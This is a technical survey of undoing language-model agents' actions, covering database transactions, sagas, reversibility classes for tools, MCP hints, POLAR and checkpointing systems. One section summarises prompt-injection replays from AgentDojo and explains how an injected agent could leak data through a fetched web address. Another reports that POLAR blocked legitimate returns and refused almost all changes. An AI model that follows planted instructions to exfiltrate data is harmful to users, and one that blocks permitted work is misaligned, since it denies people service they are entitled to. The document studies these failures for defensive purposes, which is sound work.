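# Transactional rollback for the actions of language-model agents

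## What does it mean to undo an agent's action?

Transactional rollback for language-model agents is a family of techniques for reversing changes that an AI agent has made to files, databases and outside services. An agent here is a program in which a language model chooses actions step by step and receives their results. People use agents to edit software, administer servers and book travel, and some of the changes agents make are mistakes. The rollback techniques come mostly from database research of the 1970s and 1980s, when engineers had to decide what a bank's computer should do if it failed halfway through a payment. Most of the systems that apply them to agents date from 2025 and 2026.

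An agent's action can change state in several places at once. Undoing it requires specifying which of those places to restore to an earlier state and having a way to restore them.

### How an agent acts

A language model produces text, so to act it needs software around it, which engineers call a runtime or a harness. Anthropic's documentation page *How tool use works* describes the cycle for its Claude models. The runtime sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, each with a name and a description of its inputs. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs, such as a city and two dates for a hotel-booking tool. The model never executes anything itself. The runtime runs the matching code, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which either asks for another tool or writes a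 final answer. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle for OpenAI's models, and notes that by default the model decides when to use tools and how many to use.

An effect is any change that a tool call makes outside the model's text. Sending an email or updating a customer record has an effect worth reversing, but looking up the weather does not. The runtime sits between the model and the tools, so it can record, hold or refuse a call. However, it cannot always predict everything a call will do, since a single shell command can alter thousands of files.

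The model's only record of what has happened is the conversation. Deleting the last ten messages removes the record of those steps, but the files, bookings and emails they produced remain.

### Three kinds of state

The first kind of state is the conversation. The second is local state, which consists of the files, running programs and databases that the agent's operator can save and restore. The third is the outside world, which includes everything else, such as an airline's reservation system, a bank's ledger, a client's mailbox and the client. The second and third kinds differ in whether the operator controls the state, not in where it is located. For example, a database on a rented server in another country is local state if the operator can restore it. If the agent can reach a database only through another company's interface, that database belongs to the outside world, and a change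 to it is an external effect.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state, and restoring it puts back only what the copy contains. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data-cleaning agent that corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report of its corrections. If the user restores the local files to an earlier point, the report disappears or reverts, but the database keeps the corrections. The report and the database then no longer match, even though the restore worked as designed.

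The opposite mismatch can occur when the files are restored but the conversation is not. The conversation then describes edits that no longer exist, which can mislead the model about what it still has to do. Cutting the conversation back as well removes the false history, but, as Guo and colleagues point out, it also removes the evidence of what the agent tried and why it failed. Cline, a coding agent that runs inside a programmer's editor, lets the user restore the project files, the task history, or both.

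Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, put the general case into a small formal model after examining 12 checkpoint systems for agents. They treat the agent system as a set of components, such as the main agent, the conversation and the file system, each with its own sequence of states. A checkpoint covers some subset K of them. Rolling back at time t then produces a combination of three parts:

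(components in K, as saved; components outside K, in whatever state they happen to have; the outside world, as it is at time t)

Even if K contains every component of the agent system, the outside world stays at time t. Even a perfectly accurate restore can therefore produce a combination of states that never existed together before.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, distinguishes three kinds of rollback: reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished workflow, and undoing a change that has already taken effect outside the agent, such as a payment. All three are uncommon in practice. The survey ranks rollback as the rarest capability in the agents' lifecycle, and undoing outside effects as rarer still.

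### Transactions and the log behind them

Database engineers solved a more contained version of this problem decades ago with the transaction, a group of operations that should all take effect or all be undone. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, traced the idea to contract law, in which parties negotiate and then a signature binds all of them or none. If a transaction commits, its effects become final; if it aborts, the system discards or reverses them.

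To transfer $100 from account A, which holds $500, to account B, which holds $200, a computer has to write two new balances, $400 and $300. Atomicity means that either both writes take effect or neither does, so a crash between them cannot make $100 vanish. Consistency means that the database still satisfies its rules after the transaction, such as that no balance is below zero and that the two accounts total $700. Isolation keeps other programs from acting on the intermediate state, in which the accounts total only $600. Durability means that a power cut cannot erase the transfer once it has committed. Engineers abbreviate the four properties as ACID. According to Wikipedia's *ACID*, Haerder and Reuter coined the acronym in 1983 in *Principles of Transaction-Oriented Database Recovery*, and Gray had already named every property except isolation.

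To restore account A's balance to $500 after overwriting it with $400, the database needs the old value, which it keeps in a log. Each log record, as Gray describes it, holds the transaction's name, the time, the type of operation, the object, its old and new values, and links to the transaction's other records. In a write-ahead log, the record must reach permanent storage before the changed data does. If the power fails after the debit, the recovery program finds a record for account A but no record that the transfer committed, so it writes the old value back. If the log shows a commit but B's new balance never reached the disk, the program copies that balance, $300, from the log. Both repairs must be safe to repeat, because the power may fail again during recovery. *ARIES*, by Mohan, Haderle and colleagues, later described a full recovery method developed on this basis at IBM, including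 a way to roll back only part of a transaction.

Gray compares the log to the string that Theseus unwound in the Labyrinth and followed back to the entrance. Theseus could use the string to undo his walk in, but not the death of the Minotaur, which was not an object that the string protected.

When a reply from another computer gets lost, the log alone can't show whether the request was carried out. Suppose a runtime asks a payment service to charge $400 and gets no reply for thirty seconds. The request may never have arrived, or the service may have made the charge and the confirmation was lost. Sending the request again could charge the customer twice. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that the sender includes with the request and every retry. The receiver records which keys it has handled and carries out each request only once. Gray's design contains a forerunner, in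 which actions waiting for commit carry names, such as sequence numbers, so that the system can discard duplicates during recovery. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) reports that current agent frameworks rely on idempotency keys at the level of individual tools. A key prevents a second charge only if the receiving service recognises it, and it does not reverse the first.

### Sagas

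A transfer between two accounts at one bank takes a second or two, so the database can lock both accounts against other users until it finishes. Gray saw that this approach doesn't work for a human travel agent, who negotiates with airlines, car rental companies and hotels, perhaps over days. Each booking is a complete transaction with a separate company. Once it has gone through, the travel agent cannot abort it and can only undo it with another transaction, such as a cancellation. Gray called these compensating transactions, and proposed that each completed booking return the name and details of its compensating transaction for the system to log. If no automatic compensation would work, he suggested sending a human a request for help.

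Six years later, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, turned this pattern into a mechanism with a stated guarantee. They were concerned with transactions that last for hours or days. Such a transaction locks many records, so everybody else waits, and the risk of deadlock (two transactions each waiting for the other to let go) rises steeply with the number of records involved. Their answer was to cut the long transaction into a sequence of short ones, T1 to Tn. Each commits separately and releases its locks at once, and each except the last comes with a compensation, C1 to Cn−1. The last step needs none, because the whole saga is complete when it commits. The system then guarantees that one of two sequences will run:

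T1, T2, …, Tn

or, for some j between 0 and n − 1,

T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1

If a customer wants five seats on five flights and the process fails after the third booking, the system cancels the third booking, then the second, then the first. It cancels them in reverse because a later step may depend on an earlier one and so must be undone first.

Compensation reverses a step's effect on the current state rather than restoring an old value. Suppose a flight has 100 seats reserved, a saga reserves one more, and three other customers then book one seat each, bringing the total to 104. The correct compensation subtracts one from the current total, leaving 103. Resetting the total to 100 would erase the other customers' reservations. Garcia-Molina and Salem describe compensation as undoing the step "from a semantic point of view", and they accept that the database may never return to its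 earlier state.

They also accept a loss of isolation. Between T1 and C1 anybody can see the reservation, and somebody may act on it, for example by telling a customer that the flight is full. A later cancellation frees the seat but does not bring that customer back.

### What an agent changes

The original saga mechanism assumes that programmers have written all the steps and compensations before the saga starts. An agent's steps aren't known in advance, because the model picks each tool call after reading the result of the last one, and it may combine calls in ways no programmer considered. Garcia-Molina and Salem did allow the system to store a compensation as late as when its step was ready to commit, so a runtime could in principle work out each compensation call by call. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) goes further and has a language model write the compensations, with a separate check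 on the result.

The second difference is that an agent's calls cross systems that have no common transaction manager. When a single transaction spans several databases, a coordinating program can make it atomic with two-phase commit. The coordinator first checks whether every database is prepared to commit. A database that confirms can no longer abort on its own. If all of them confirm, the coordinator tells them to commit; otherwise, the whole transaction aborts. Gray compares this to a wedding, with the coordinator as the minister. An airline, a hotel chain and a mail server share no such protocol, and an agent that calls all three through their ordinary interfaces cannot impose one. Mohammadi and colleagues state that software sitting above the tools cannot make several unrelated services release their effects as one indivisible step.

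Agents also fail in ways that databases do not detect. An agent that deletes a file the user needed, or writes the wrong figures into a database, has typically made a valid tool call that was reported as successful, so the error is harder to notice than a crash. Guo and colleagues warn that an agent working without human review may break a live system before the user sees the mistake. Human error was a problem for databases too. Gray estimated that at least one transaction in a hundred fails because of a data-entry or authorisation error. His abort mechanism covers errors found before commit, whereas an agent's error may not be found until many tool calls later, after other steps have built on it.

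### A trip without a car

Travel bookings have been the standard example since Gray's paper. Chang and Geng describe a flight booking that fails while the hotel reservation stays active, and Mohammadi and colleagues use a holiday that needs a flight, a hotel, a car and a confirmation email. The version below adds illustrative prices to make the difficulties easier to see.

A client asks an agent to arrange a trip to a site that nobody can reach without a car. The agent makes four tool calls, in this order:

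| Tool call | Result | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Book a flight | Succeeds | $400, refundable |
| Book a hotel | Succeeds | $300, with a $40 cancellation fee |
| Email a confirmation to the client | Succeeds | None |
| Book a car | Fails | Without a car, the trip is useless |

The agent has now committed $700 of the client's money to a trip that will not work, and the client has an email confirming the trip. No single database holds the flight, the hotel booking and the email, so there is no transaction to abort. If the runtime restored the conversation to the moment before the first call, both bookings and the email would remain, but the model would have no record of them.

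The agent could now look for another car or give up on the trip. If it gives up, somebody has to cancel the bookings and pay the $40 fee. The client may already have read the email and begun to plan around it. It is also unclear whether the agent should have been able to send that email before it knew about the car.

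## Which tool calls can be undone?

The agent in the travel example had permission to make all four of its calls, but that did not determine whether anyone could reverse the results. Reversing a call may require different permissions from making it. For instance, an agent that can remove a colleague from a shared workspace may not have permission to add the colleague back. Some effects are beyond the reach of any permission. Once a recipient has read an email, even an agent with full control of the mail server cannot undo that.

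If a runtime could identify reversible calls in advance, it could let the agent make those freely and pause for human review before the others. Researchers have tried labelling each tool by hand, and have also tried using software to search, before each call, for further calls that would reverse it.

### Three conditions for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly:

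1. A full record of the prior state exists, either in a version history that the agent can reach or in a copy made before the call.
2. The agent already has the authority to write that state back without another person's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Suppose an agent takes down a product page from an online shop. The shop's audit log keeps the full text, which meets the first condition. The second isn't met if only a manager may publish pages, and the third isn't met once a customer has looked for the product and bought it elsewhere.

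The conditions don't cover a malfunctioning tool that does something other than what the agent requested. Even when they are met, restoring an old copy can erase work that somebody has done since, as Waghmare and Sufi confirmed in experiments with files, Git and SQLite.

### Five classes of tool call

Waghmare and Sufi use these conditions in a scheme of five classes, each with a suggested policy for the agent:

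| Class | Name | What recovery requires | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing, because the call changes no outside state | Act |
| R1 | Restorable | The three conditions above | Act, then notify |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further action that leads to an acceptable equivalent state, at a limited cost that the agent can know | Ask, or use a budget approved beforehand |
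| R3 | Hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unlimited effort; includes changes to access, credentials, availability and physical state | Ask each time |
| R4 | Irreversible | Recovery is impossible, as after a disclosure or permanent destruction | Never act without explicit authorisation |

A call with several effects takes the class of its worst effect, and a call that the classifier does not recognise goes into R4. Rules can lower the class for particular inputs. For example, a tool that runs any database command starts with the class of the most harmful command it accepts, and a rule can then exempt a narrow form of command that only reads data. Such a rule is harder to write than it looks, because a command that begins with SELECT, the usual word for reading data, can call a function that changes data.

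Operators can also lower a call's class by preparing for recovery. If the runtime confirms that it has saved a copy of a private file before an edit, the edit can count as R1. If the copy fails, the call returns to its original class. The classifier checks only that somebody has declared and confirmed the copy, so the operator has to provide the backup and the means of restoring it. No backup can lower the class of a disclosure.

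Under these definitions, the flight booking in the travel example is R2. Cancelling it costs nothing, but it is not R1 because the airline has already received the booking and may have turned another customer away. The hotel booking is also R2, with a known cancellation cost of $40. The confirmation email is R4 because delivering content to an outsider counts as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. The car booking failed and left nothing to undo, but a runtime has to classify a call before its outcome is known. That call would be R2 if the rental company stated a limited cancellation fee in advance.

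A client who had approved up to $50 in cancellation fees could therefore have let the agent book the flight and hotel on its own, but the agent would have needed explicit authorisation to send the email.

The classes do not measure severity. A supplier may refund a mistaken $50,000 order in full, but the buyer could miss its payroll while waiting for the money. Waghmare and Sufi therefore use reversibility to supplement limits on severity and authority.

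### The hints that tools already carry

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems, already lets tools include some information about their effects. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, describes how servers and clients communicate. A server is a program that offers tools, such as one for using a company's booking system. A client, which is part of the agent's runtime, requests the server's list of tools and passes the model's tool calls to it.

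A tool's entry in that list may include four optional hints about its behaviour, which Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* defines as follows:

| Hint | Meaning if true | What a client should assume if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | The tool can make changes |
| Destructive | The tool can do more than add to what is there | It can |
| Idempotent | Repeating a call with the same inputs has no further effect | Repeating it does have an effect |
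| Open-world | The tool deals with an unpredictable set of outside entities, as web search does | It does |

None of the four hints identifies an action that would reverse the call, what that action would cost or who may carry it out. Hints may also be false, since a server can mark a tool as read-only and then delete the user's files. The specification therefore requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. According to a blog post from the project, Model Context Protocol (2026), protocol co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked what use a client could make of a flag it could not trust. The post advises developers to use hints for features such as confirmation prompts and to rely on enforced controls for guarantees. It adds that many servers provide no hints. A Model Context Protocol interest group is assessing whether the existing four are adequate.

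To see how much the hints leave out, Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 tools on 20 MCP servers and gave each tool a class:

| Class | Tools | Share of registry |
|---|---|---|
| R0 (no effect) | 333 | 62% |
| R1 (restorable) | 31 | 6% |
| R2 (compensable) | 18 | 3% |
| R3 (hard to recover) | 39 | 7% |
| R4 (irreversible) | 115 | 21% |

Of the 203 tools that can change something, more than half are in R4 and fewer than one in six are in R1. These figures count tools, so they do not measure how often agents make irreversible calls. An agent might edit files a thousand times for every payment it makes. The labels also do not account for backups that an operator has arranged.

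Waghmare and Sufi then translated the hints into classes. Read-only tools became R0. Of the rest, open-world tools became R4, destructive closed-world tools became R3, and non-destructive closed-world tools became R1. Of the 481 tools with hints they could compare, 363 had the same class in the registry and 118 had a different one. The hint-based class was higher, and so more cautious, for 85 of those 118 and lower for 33, including ten tools with read-only hints that the registry puts in R4.

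No combination of hints translates into R2. A hotel-booking tool with an open-world hint would become R4, the same class as a tool that publishes a customer's medical records, even if cancelling the room costs only $40. A runtime that classifies tools by their hints and stops for approval at R2 and above would stop for 41 tools that need no approval under the registry and let through 20 that do.

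### How reliable are the labels?

Those differences are errors in the hints only if the registry is right, and the evidence for that is weak. All its labels are drafts, which Waghmare and Sufi wrote and audited with AI assistance. Sufi himself was the sole reviewer in the only completed human review. He explained his ratings for nine tools, including one rating that followed an AI recommendation, and approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for another 139. He left two tools unrated for lack of evidence. His ratings matched the registry for 75 of the 148 tools he rated, and were higher for 67 and lower for six.

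The 51% match rate understates agreement across the whole registry because the review included every R1 and R2 tool, though those classes make up only 9% of it. Weighting each class by its size in the registry raises the rate to about 74%. Sufi's ratings agreed with 28 of the 34 sampled R0 labels and 30 of the 34 R4 labels.

However, they agreed with only one of the 31 R1 labels. Sufi moved 15 of those tools to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. This is the most worrying result of the review, because R1 is the class in which the suggested policy lets an agent make changes without asking.

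Some of the disagreement comes from the definitions. Under the specification, incidental notifications don't affect how a change is classified, so an edit that triggers an automatic email to outsiders can still be R1. A reviewer who counts that email as a disclosure will choose a higher class. Other disagreements were about who could carry out the recovery. The AI suggestions also contained mistakes, such as an R0 rating for a browser search tool that can write its output to a file.

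The classifier passed all 738 checks of its rules, but Waghmare and Sufi derived the expected answers from the same rules. The checks therefore test whether the software applies the labels correctly, but not whether the labels themselves are correct. Waghmare and Sufi do not claim independent agreement, and they acknowledge that the three-person review they had proposed did not take place.

### Replaying recorded runs

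Waghmare and Sufi also estimated how a policy based on the classes would have affected 2,158 recorded runs of agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. Of these, 1,112 came from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. The other 1,046 came from AgentDojo, which tests prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in text the agent will read. In all, 949 runs contained an attack and 1,209 were benign.

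For each recorded call, the researchers determined whether the policy would have required approval. They compared the policy with a simple read/write rule, which requires approval for calls that change something and allows reads. The attacker achieved their goal in 47 runs, and the researchers could attribute the attack to a particular call in 29 of them.

| Policy | Attack calls stopped for approval, out of 29 | Approval requests in benign runs |
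|---|---|---|
| Read/write rule | 18 | 1,895 |
| Classes with session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| The same, with web reading treated as an ordinary read | 18 | 1,891 |

Once the agent has read data, the session guard raises to R4 any call that could send data out, unless the operator has approved the destination. Fetching a web page is a read, but it can also send data out, because an attacker can have the agent put stolen data in the address, which goes to whoever runs the site. All 11 extra cases come from AgentDojo's simulated Slack workspace and depend on treating web reading as a way to send data out. Without that assumption, the policy catches the same number of attacks as the read/write rule.

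The advantage therefore comes from tracking the session rather than from the reversibility labels, since the registry itself puts web fetching in R0. Model Context Protocol's post on hints makes the related point that the risk of one tool depends on which others the agent can use. It cites the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally.

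The classes also did not give the agent more freedom than the read/write rule. Each policy would have interrupted a benign run about 1.6 times on average. Of the 770 benign runs that had originally succeeded, 119 would have finished without an interruption under the classes and 118 under the read/write rule. A budget for R2 calls might have reduced the interruptions, but the replay did not include one.

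The replay also provides little evidence of the registry's accuracy, because the benchmarks use their own tools, which the researchers had to classify separately. The runs were already complete, so nobody approved or refused anything, and the agent never had to respond to a refusal.

### Searching for a way back

A fixed label cannot account for everything that has happened before a call. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) instead waits until just before the agent makes each call, then searches for a way to reverse it. This requires someone to first write an ontology for the domain, which here means a formal description of how each tool's effects can be reversed. The ontology uses five relations, each with a score. In the scores, w is the writer's confidence in the description, greater than 0 and at most 1.

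| Relation | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses the effect | w |
| The tool can reverse its own effect while a stated condition holds | w if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool compensates for the effect, with some loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| The call uses up something irreplaceable, such as a single-use certificate | 0 |
| The call has an external side effect, such as an outbound message | 0 |

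Before a call that would change something, POLAR reconstructs the current state from the database and the calls already made. It then searches the ontology for a sequence of steps that would reverse the proposed change. The score of a sequence π is that of its weakest step:

φ(π) = the minimum of φ(u) over all steps u in π

POLAR refuses the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80. It does not use a language model for this decision.

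The hotel booking shows how much POLAR's decisions depend on the numbers in the ontology. The $40 fee is about 13% of the $300 price, so suppose the loss is 0.13. With a confidence of 0.95, the score is 0.95 × (1 − 0.13), or about 0.83, and the booking goes ahead. With a confidence of 0.90, the score is about 0.78 and POLAR refuses. The email scores 0 at any confidence.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six small or mid-sized models on the airline, retail and telecom tasks in τ²-bench. They attempted 150 runs for each combination of model and domain. The benchmark's average task reward rose in eight of the 18 combinations. It rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four models in the airline domain, but fell for the two that had scored highest there without POLAR. It fell for five of the six models in retail, by as much as 0.24. The retail tools that POLAR blocked most often handle returns and exchanges,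 which customers may legitimately request.

A further test casts doubt on whether the search caused the airline gains. The airline ontology contains no exact inverses, because rebooking a cancelled trip creates a new reservation number. When Kang and colleagues allowed POLAR to use only exact inverses, it refused almost every change. Reward still rose by 0.087, versus 0.080 for the full version in the same tests. The search therefore had no demonstrated advantage over refusing almost every change. Kang and colleagues also did not carry out the proposed reversals or record whether the blocked calls would have caused harm.

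### Declared labels or computed ones?

Both methods depend on people describing tools correctly. POLAR calculates its answer from relations and weights that a person wrote. If the ontology describes how to cancel a booking but leaves out that the tool also emails the customer, the search can find the cancellation and approve the call, even though the email can't be unsent. A registry label can contain the same mistake, but a reviewer can spot it more easily in a single entry with a stated reason.

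The search is more useful than a fixed label when reversibility changes over time. If a hotel allows free cancellation until Friday, POLAR can check the date before the agent books, provided the ontology includes the deadline. A label on the booking tool would not change after the deadline. But labels are easier to extend to many unrelated tools, since POLAR needs a separate set of relations for each new domain. Waghmare and Sufi suggest that the two methods could work together but have not tested the combination.

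For now, labels are best supported for calls that only read or disclose information, where Sufi's ratings mostly matched the registry. They are least dependable for the changes that rollback is meant to handle. A wrong label on such a change can cause an unnecessary request for approval, but it can also lead a runtime such as Atomix to mishandle the change, because Atomix uses a tool's description to decide how to handle its effects. An operator who wants to treat a call as restorable should first run the reversal on a test copy and compare the result with the original state.

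## How are files, processes and databases restored?

A change to a private file can be undone only if someone saved the old version beforehand. An operator can save it in several ways, which differ in how much data they copy, how long they take and which parts of the agent's environment they miss. The time matters because agents work quickly. *Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 3.34 seconds per turn, or exchange between the model and its tools, for agents on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. A two-second checkpoint would make such a turn more than 50% longer.

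### Full copies and copy-on-write

The simplest checkpoint is a full copy of the agent's working folder. To restore it, the runtime replaces the current folder with the copy. The time required grows with the size of the folder, even if the agent has changed only one line. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 100 milliseconds to 10 seconds.

Copy-on-write avoids copying data that has not changed. The checkpoint freezes the existing files, and the live workspace keeps using the same stored data. When the agent writes to a file, the filesystem first copies the part that will change. To restore the checkpoint, the runtime returns to the frozen data and drops the newer copies.

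Suppose a project occupies 2 GB and the runtime takes ten checkpoints. After each one, the agent changes a few bytes of a 10 MB file, all within one 4 KB block, the unit in which the filesystem stores data. Leaving aside the filesystem's own records, the checkpoints need this much extra space:

| Method | Per checkpoint | Ten checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy | 2 GB | 20 GB |
| Copy-on-write by file | 10 MB | 100 MB |
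| Copy-on-write by block | 4 KB | 40 KB |

Sharing blocks saves less than this on real edits. When Dong and colleagues replayed agents' edits to files of 128 to 256 KB, it cut the data written per edit from 320.5 KB to 174 KB, including the filesystem's records. The method still suits agents well, because in the recorded runs they analysed, an average step changed about 0.005% of the file data and 12.2% of the process memory.

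Many Linux systems implement copy-on-write with layers. OverlayFS, a standard Linux filesystem, puts one writable layer on top of read-only ones and looks for each file from the top down. If the agent deletes a file, a marker in the top layer hides the version below. A system could then make a checkpoint by freezing the top layer and adding an empty one above it. However, OverlayFS fixes its layers when it is mounted, so changing them means closing every open file and restarting the agent's process, which took 0.4 to 17 seconds in Dong and colleagues' workloads. Their modified version, DeltaFS, switches layers in 0.19 milliseconds while files are open.

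### Version-control commits

Programmers already use Git to save versions of the files it tracks. Each saved version is called a commit, but despite the name, it does not make a transaction final. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes a coding assistant that gives each task its own Git branch and working folder. If the user has uncommitted changes, the assistant copies them into the new folder and commits them as a baseline. When it merges the task, it applies only the changes made after that baseline, so the user's unfinished work stays out of the merge.

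This approach misses some of an agent's changes. Shell commands also install packages, create build files and edit settings, and Git does not save untracked files. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) counts Git among the improvised methods with this weakness. The assistant in *KISS Sorcar* also needs a repository with at least one commit. Without one, it works directly in the user's folder without this protection.

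### Saving a running process

An agent may spend ten minutes loading a dataset into a Python session and then start a test server. A copy of the files contains neither the loaded data nor the running server.

CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore In Userspace) is a Linux tool that saves running processes to disk and can rebuild them later. It saves a process's memory, along with records of its threads, its open files and the pipes that connect it to other processes. To save time, it can write only the memory pages that have changed since the last checkpoint. It can also restart a process before loading all its memory, then load each page when the process first needs it.

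CRIU reopens files by name during a restore but does not save their contents, so something else must first put the right versions in place. *Toward Systems Foundations for Agentic Exploration* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a further problem with live network connections to other computers. The two ends of a connection number the data they exchange. Restoring one end returns its count to an earlier value but leaves the other end's count unchanged, so the two no longer match.

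A virtual machine snapshot covers more because it saves a whole simulated computer. *Safe to Resume?*, by Wu and colleagues, describes how this works in E2B, a service that provides sandboxes, which are environments where an agent can run commands without affecting the rest of the computer. E2B briefly pauses the sandbox, saves its files and memory, and lets it continue. An application can then start several new sandboxes from the same snapshot.

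Xu and colleagues timed six general-purpose tools, five of them on one Linux server. The table shows how many seconds each took to save and restore state once. Docker and Podman run containers, which are sandboxes that share the host's operating system. The researchers built checkpoint-lite by combining CRIU and OverlayFS.

| Tool | What it saves | No changed data | 2 GB of changed memory | 2 GB of changed files |
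|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRIU | Processes | 0.06 | 1.4 | Not covered |
| Docker | Files | 0.4 | Not covered | 6.9 |
| Podman | Files | 0.8 | Not covered | 12.9 |
| Podman with CRIU | Both | 1.7 | 18.2 | 26.6 |
| checkpoint-lite | Both | 0.4 | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| Amazon virtual machine | Whole machine | 353 | Not measured | Not measured |

Any of the five local tools would be fast enough for a single checkpoint before a risky command, but Xu and colleagues judge them too slow for an agent that backtracks often.

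Process checkpoints become even slower under heavy use. Wu, Chang and colleagues ran CRIU on a server with fast local disks. Saving 16 processes of 128 MB at once took 1.3 seconds, and saving 64 processes of 1 GB took 47 seconds. Snapshots with ZFS, a copy-on-write filesystem, took at most 22 milliseconds. On a busy server, then, saving the processes takes most of the time in a full checkpoint.

### Database transactions and branches

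A database that runs inside the sandbox consists of files and processes, so a full checkpoint of the sandbox covers it. For a database on another server, the operator can use the database's own transactions. The agent makes its changes in an open transaction, and the operator either checks and commits the transaction or aborts it.

Holding a database transaction open works for short tasks. If it stays open while a model takes twenty more steps or a person reviews the result, other users may have to wait for the locked records. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed sagas to address this problem.

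A database branch avoids the long wait. It is a separate version of the database that starts with the original's contents. The agent can commit any number of transactions on the branch, and the operator can undo them all by deleting it. Neon offers such branches for the database system Postgres. Xu and colleagues report that each branch takes seconds to create, but they want creation to take less than a millisecond for agents that branch at every step. A delay of a few seconds is acceptable before one large change to a customer database. Keeping the result can be harder than discarding it, because someone has to merge the changes into the original database, which other users may have altered in the meantime.

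### Why files and processes must match

Suppose an agent edits a price list and restarts a test server, which loads the new prices into memory. The operator then restores the old price list but leaves the server running. The server still uses the new prices, and if it later saves its data, it will overwrite the restored file.

Restoring only the process causes the reverse problem, since its memory then refers to files that have changed. A consistent checkpoint avoids both by saving files and memory as they stood at the same moment. Dong and colleagues list three ways in which simply running a file tool and a process tool together can fail:

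- The two tools save their parts at different times.
- A crash leaves half a checkpoint, which the system later treats as complete.
- The restored process starts before its files are in place.

Wu, Chang and colleagues measured how much incomplete recovery matters. They chose 50 Terminal-Bench tasks that an agent had completed, interrupted each run once at a random point, and tried to continue from different kinds of saved state. They tested this both by replaying the agent's recorded actions and by using a live model, which could notice damage and try to repair it.

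| Recovery method | Tasks solved in replay | Tasks solved with a live model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 6% | 28% |
| Conversation and files | 48% | 34% |
| Restart from the beginning | 100% | 100% |

Restarting solved every task but multiplied the median time by 1.81 in replay and 1.55 with the live model. Saving the files helped a lot in replay, but with the live model the agent solved only three more of the 50 tasks than it did with the conversation alone. Wu, Chang and colleagues explain that the agent sometimes noticed missing state and took corrective steps that disturbed the environment further.

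The experiment simulated crashes, in which the running processes disappear. When an operator undoes a mistake, the processes may survive with newer data, as the price server did. Terminal-Bench relies heavily on the shell, so the gap may be smaller for agents that only edit documents. But the results show that many command-line tasks depend on more than files and a conversation.

### Making each checkpoint cheaper

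DeltaBox, the sandbox that Dong and colleagues built, copies only the differences between one checkpoint and the next. It waits until the agent has finished an action and no file is half-written, then proceeds as follows:

1. The agent's process duplicates itself with fork, a Linux operation that lets the two processes share memory until one of them writes to it. DeltaBox freezes the duplicate as a template.
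2. DeltaFS freezes the top layer of files and adds an empty one.
3. CRIU starts writing the changed memory to disk in the background, as a reserve in case DeltaBox later removes the template to free memory.
4. DeltaBox adds the checkpoint to its index. If a crash interrupts the earlier steps, the incomplete checkpoint never enters the index and no restore can use it.

All this happens while the agent waits for the model's next reply. To restore an earlier state, DeltaBox stops the current process, switches the file layers back and forks a new process from the template. The new process receives no commands until both its files and its memory are ready. A separate program holds the connections to the language model, so the template contains no live connections that a restore could break.

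Dong and colleagues compared DeltaBox with five alternatives, using recorded attempts to fix bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The agent in these recordings searched a tree of possible repairs and often returned to an earlier state. Each search had 30 rounds, with about 26 checkpoints and 28 restores on average. The mean times in milliseconds were:

| Method | Checkpoint | Restore |
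|---|---|---|
| File copy, then repeating the agent's commands | 313 | 14,221 |
| Virtual machine snapshots with Firecracker | 648 | 2,568 |
| CRIU with file copies | 568 | 610 |
| CubeSandbox | 840 | 644 |
| E2B | 1,072 | 425 |
| DeltaBox | 10.8 | 1.9 |

In a second test, Dong and colleagues replayed 12 searches from start to finish. Checkpoints and restores took about 42% of the total time with E2B and 46% with CubeSandbox. DeltaBox added only 1% to 2% to the time that the model and its actions needed.

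Part of this advantage comes from saving less. E2B and CubeSandbox save an entire virtual machine, whereas DeltaBox saves the agent's process and one managed folder. It does not save the operating system's core or files outside that folder, so a package the agent installed elsewhere would survive a rollback. CRIU with file copies is a fairer comparison, because it also works on processes and files within a sandbox. DeltaBox restored state about 330 times faster than that method. The difference in waiting time at checkpoints was smaller than the table suggests once checkpointing overlapped with the model's reply. CRIU with file copies then delayed the agent by 91 milliseconds on average, and DeltaBox did not delay it.

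The fastest restores also depend on the template. If DeltaBox has removed it, a restore from the CRIU copy takes only 9.3 milliseconds. Agents with several active threads or child processes always need the CRIU copy. Without a limit, keeping every template raised memory use 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints.

Guo and colleagues also combine file snapshots with incremental CRIU checkpoints in Planarian. After a restore, Planarian tracks changes from the restored checkpoint, so the next checkpoint does not have to copy all the memory again. In tree searches on system-administration tasks, Planarian took snapshots ten times faster than a version that made full checkpoints.

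### Skipping checkpoints that nobody needs

Crab, a runtime for agent sandboxes, reduces the number of checkpoints instead. Wu, Chang and colleagues found that more than 75% of agents' turns changed nothing that recovery would need. Those turns are hard to identify because about 60% of the tool calls in their Terminal-Bench recordings were shell commands, and a command that runs a Python script looks the same whether the script prints a number or starts a server.

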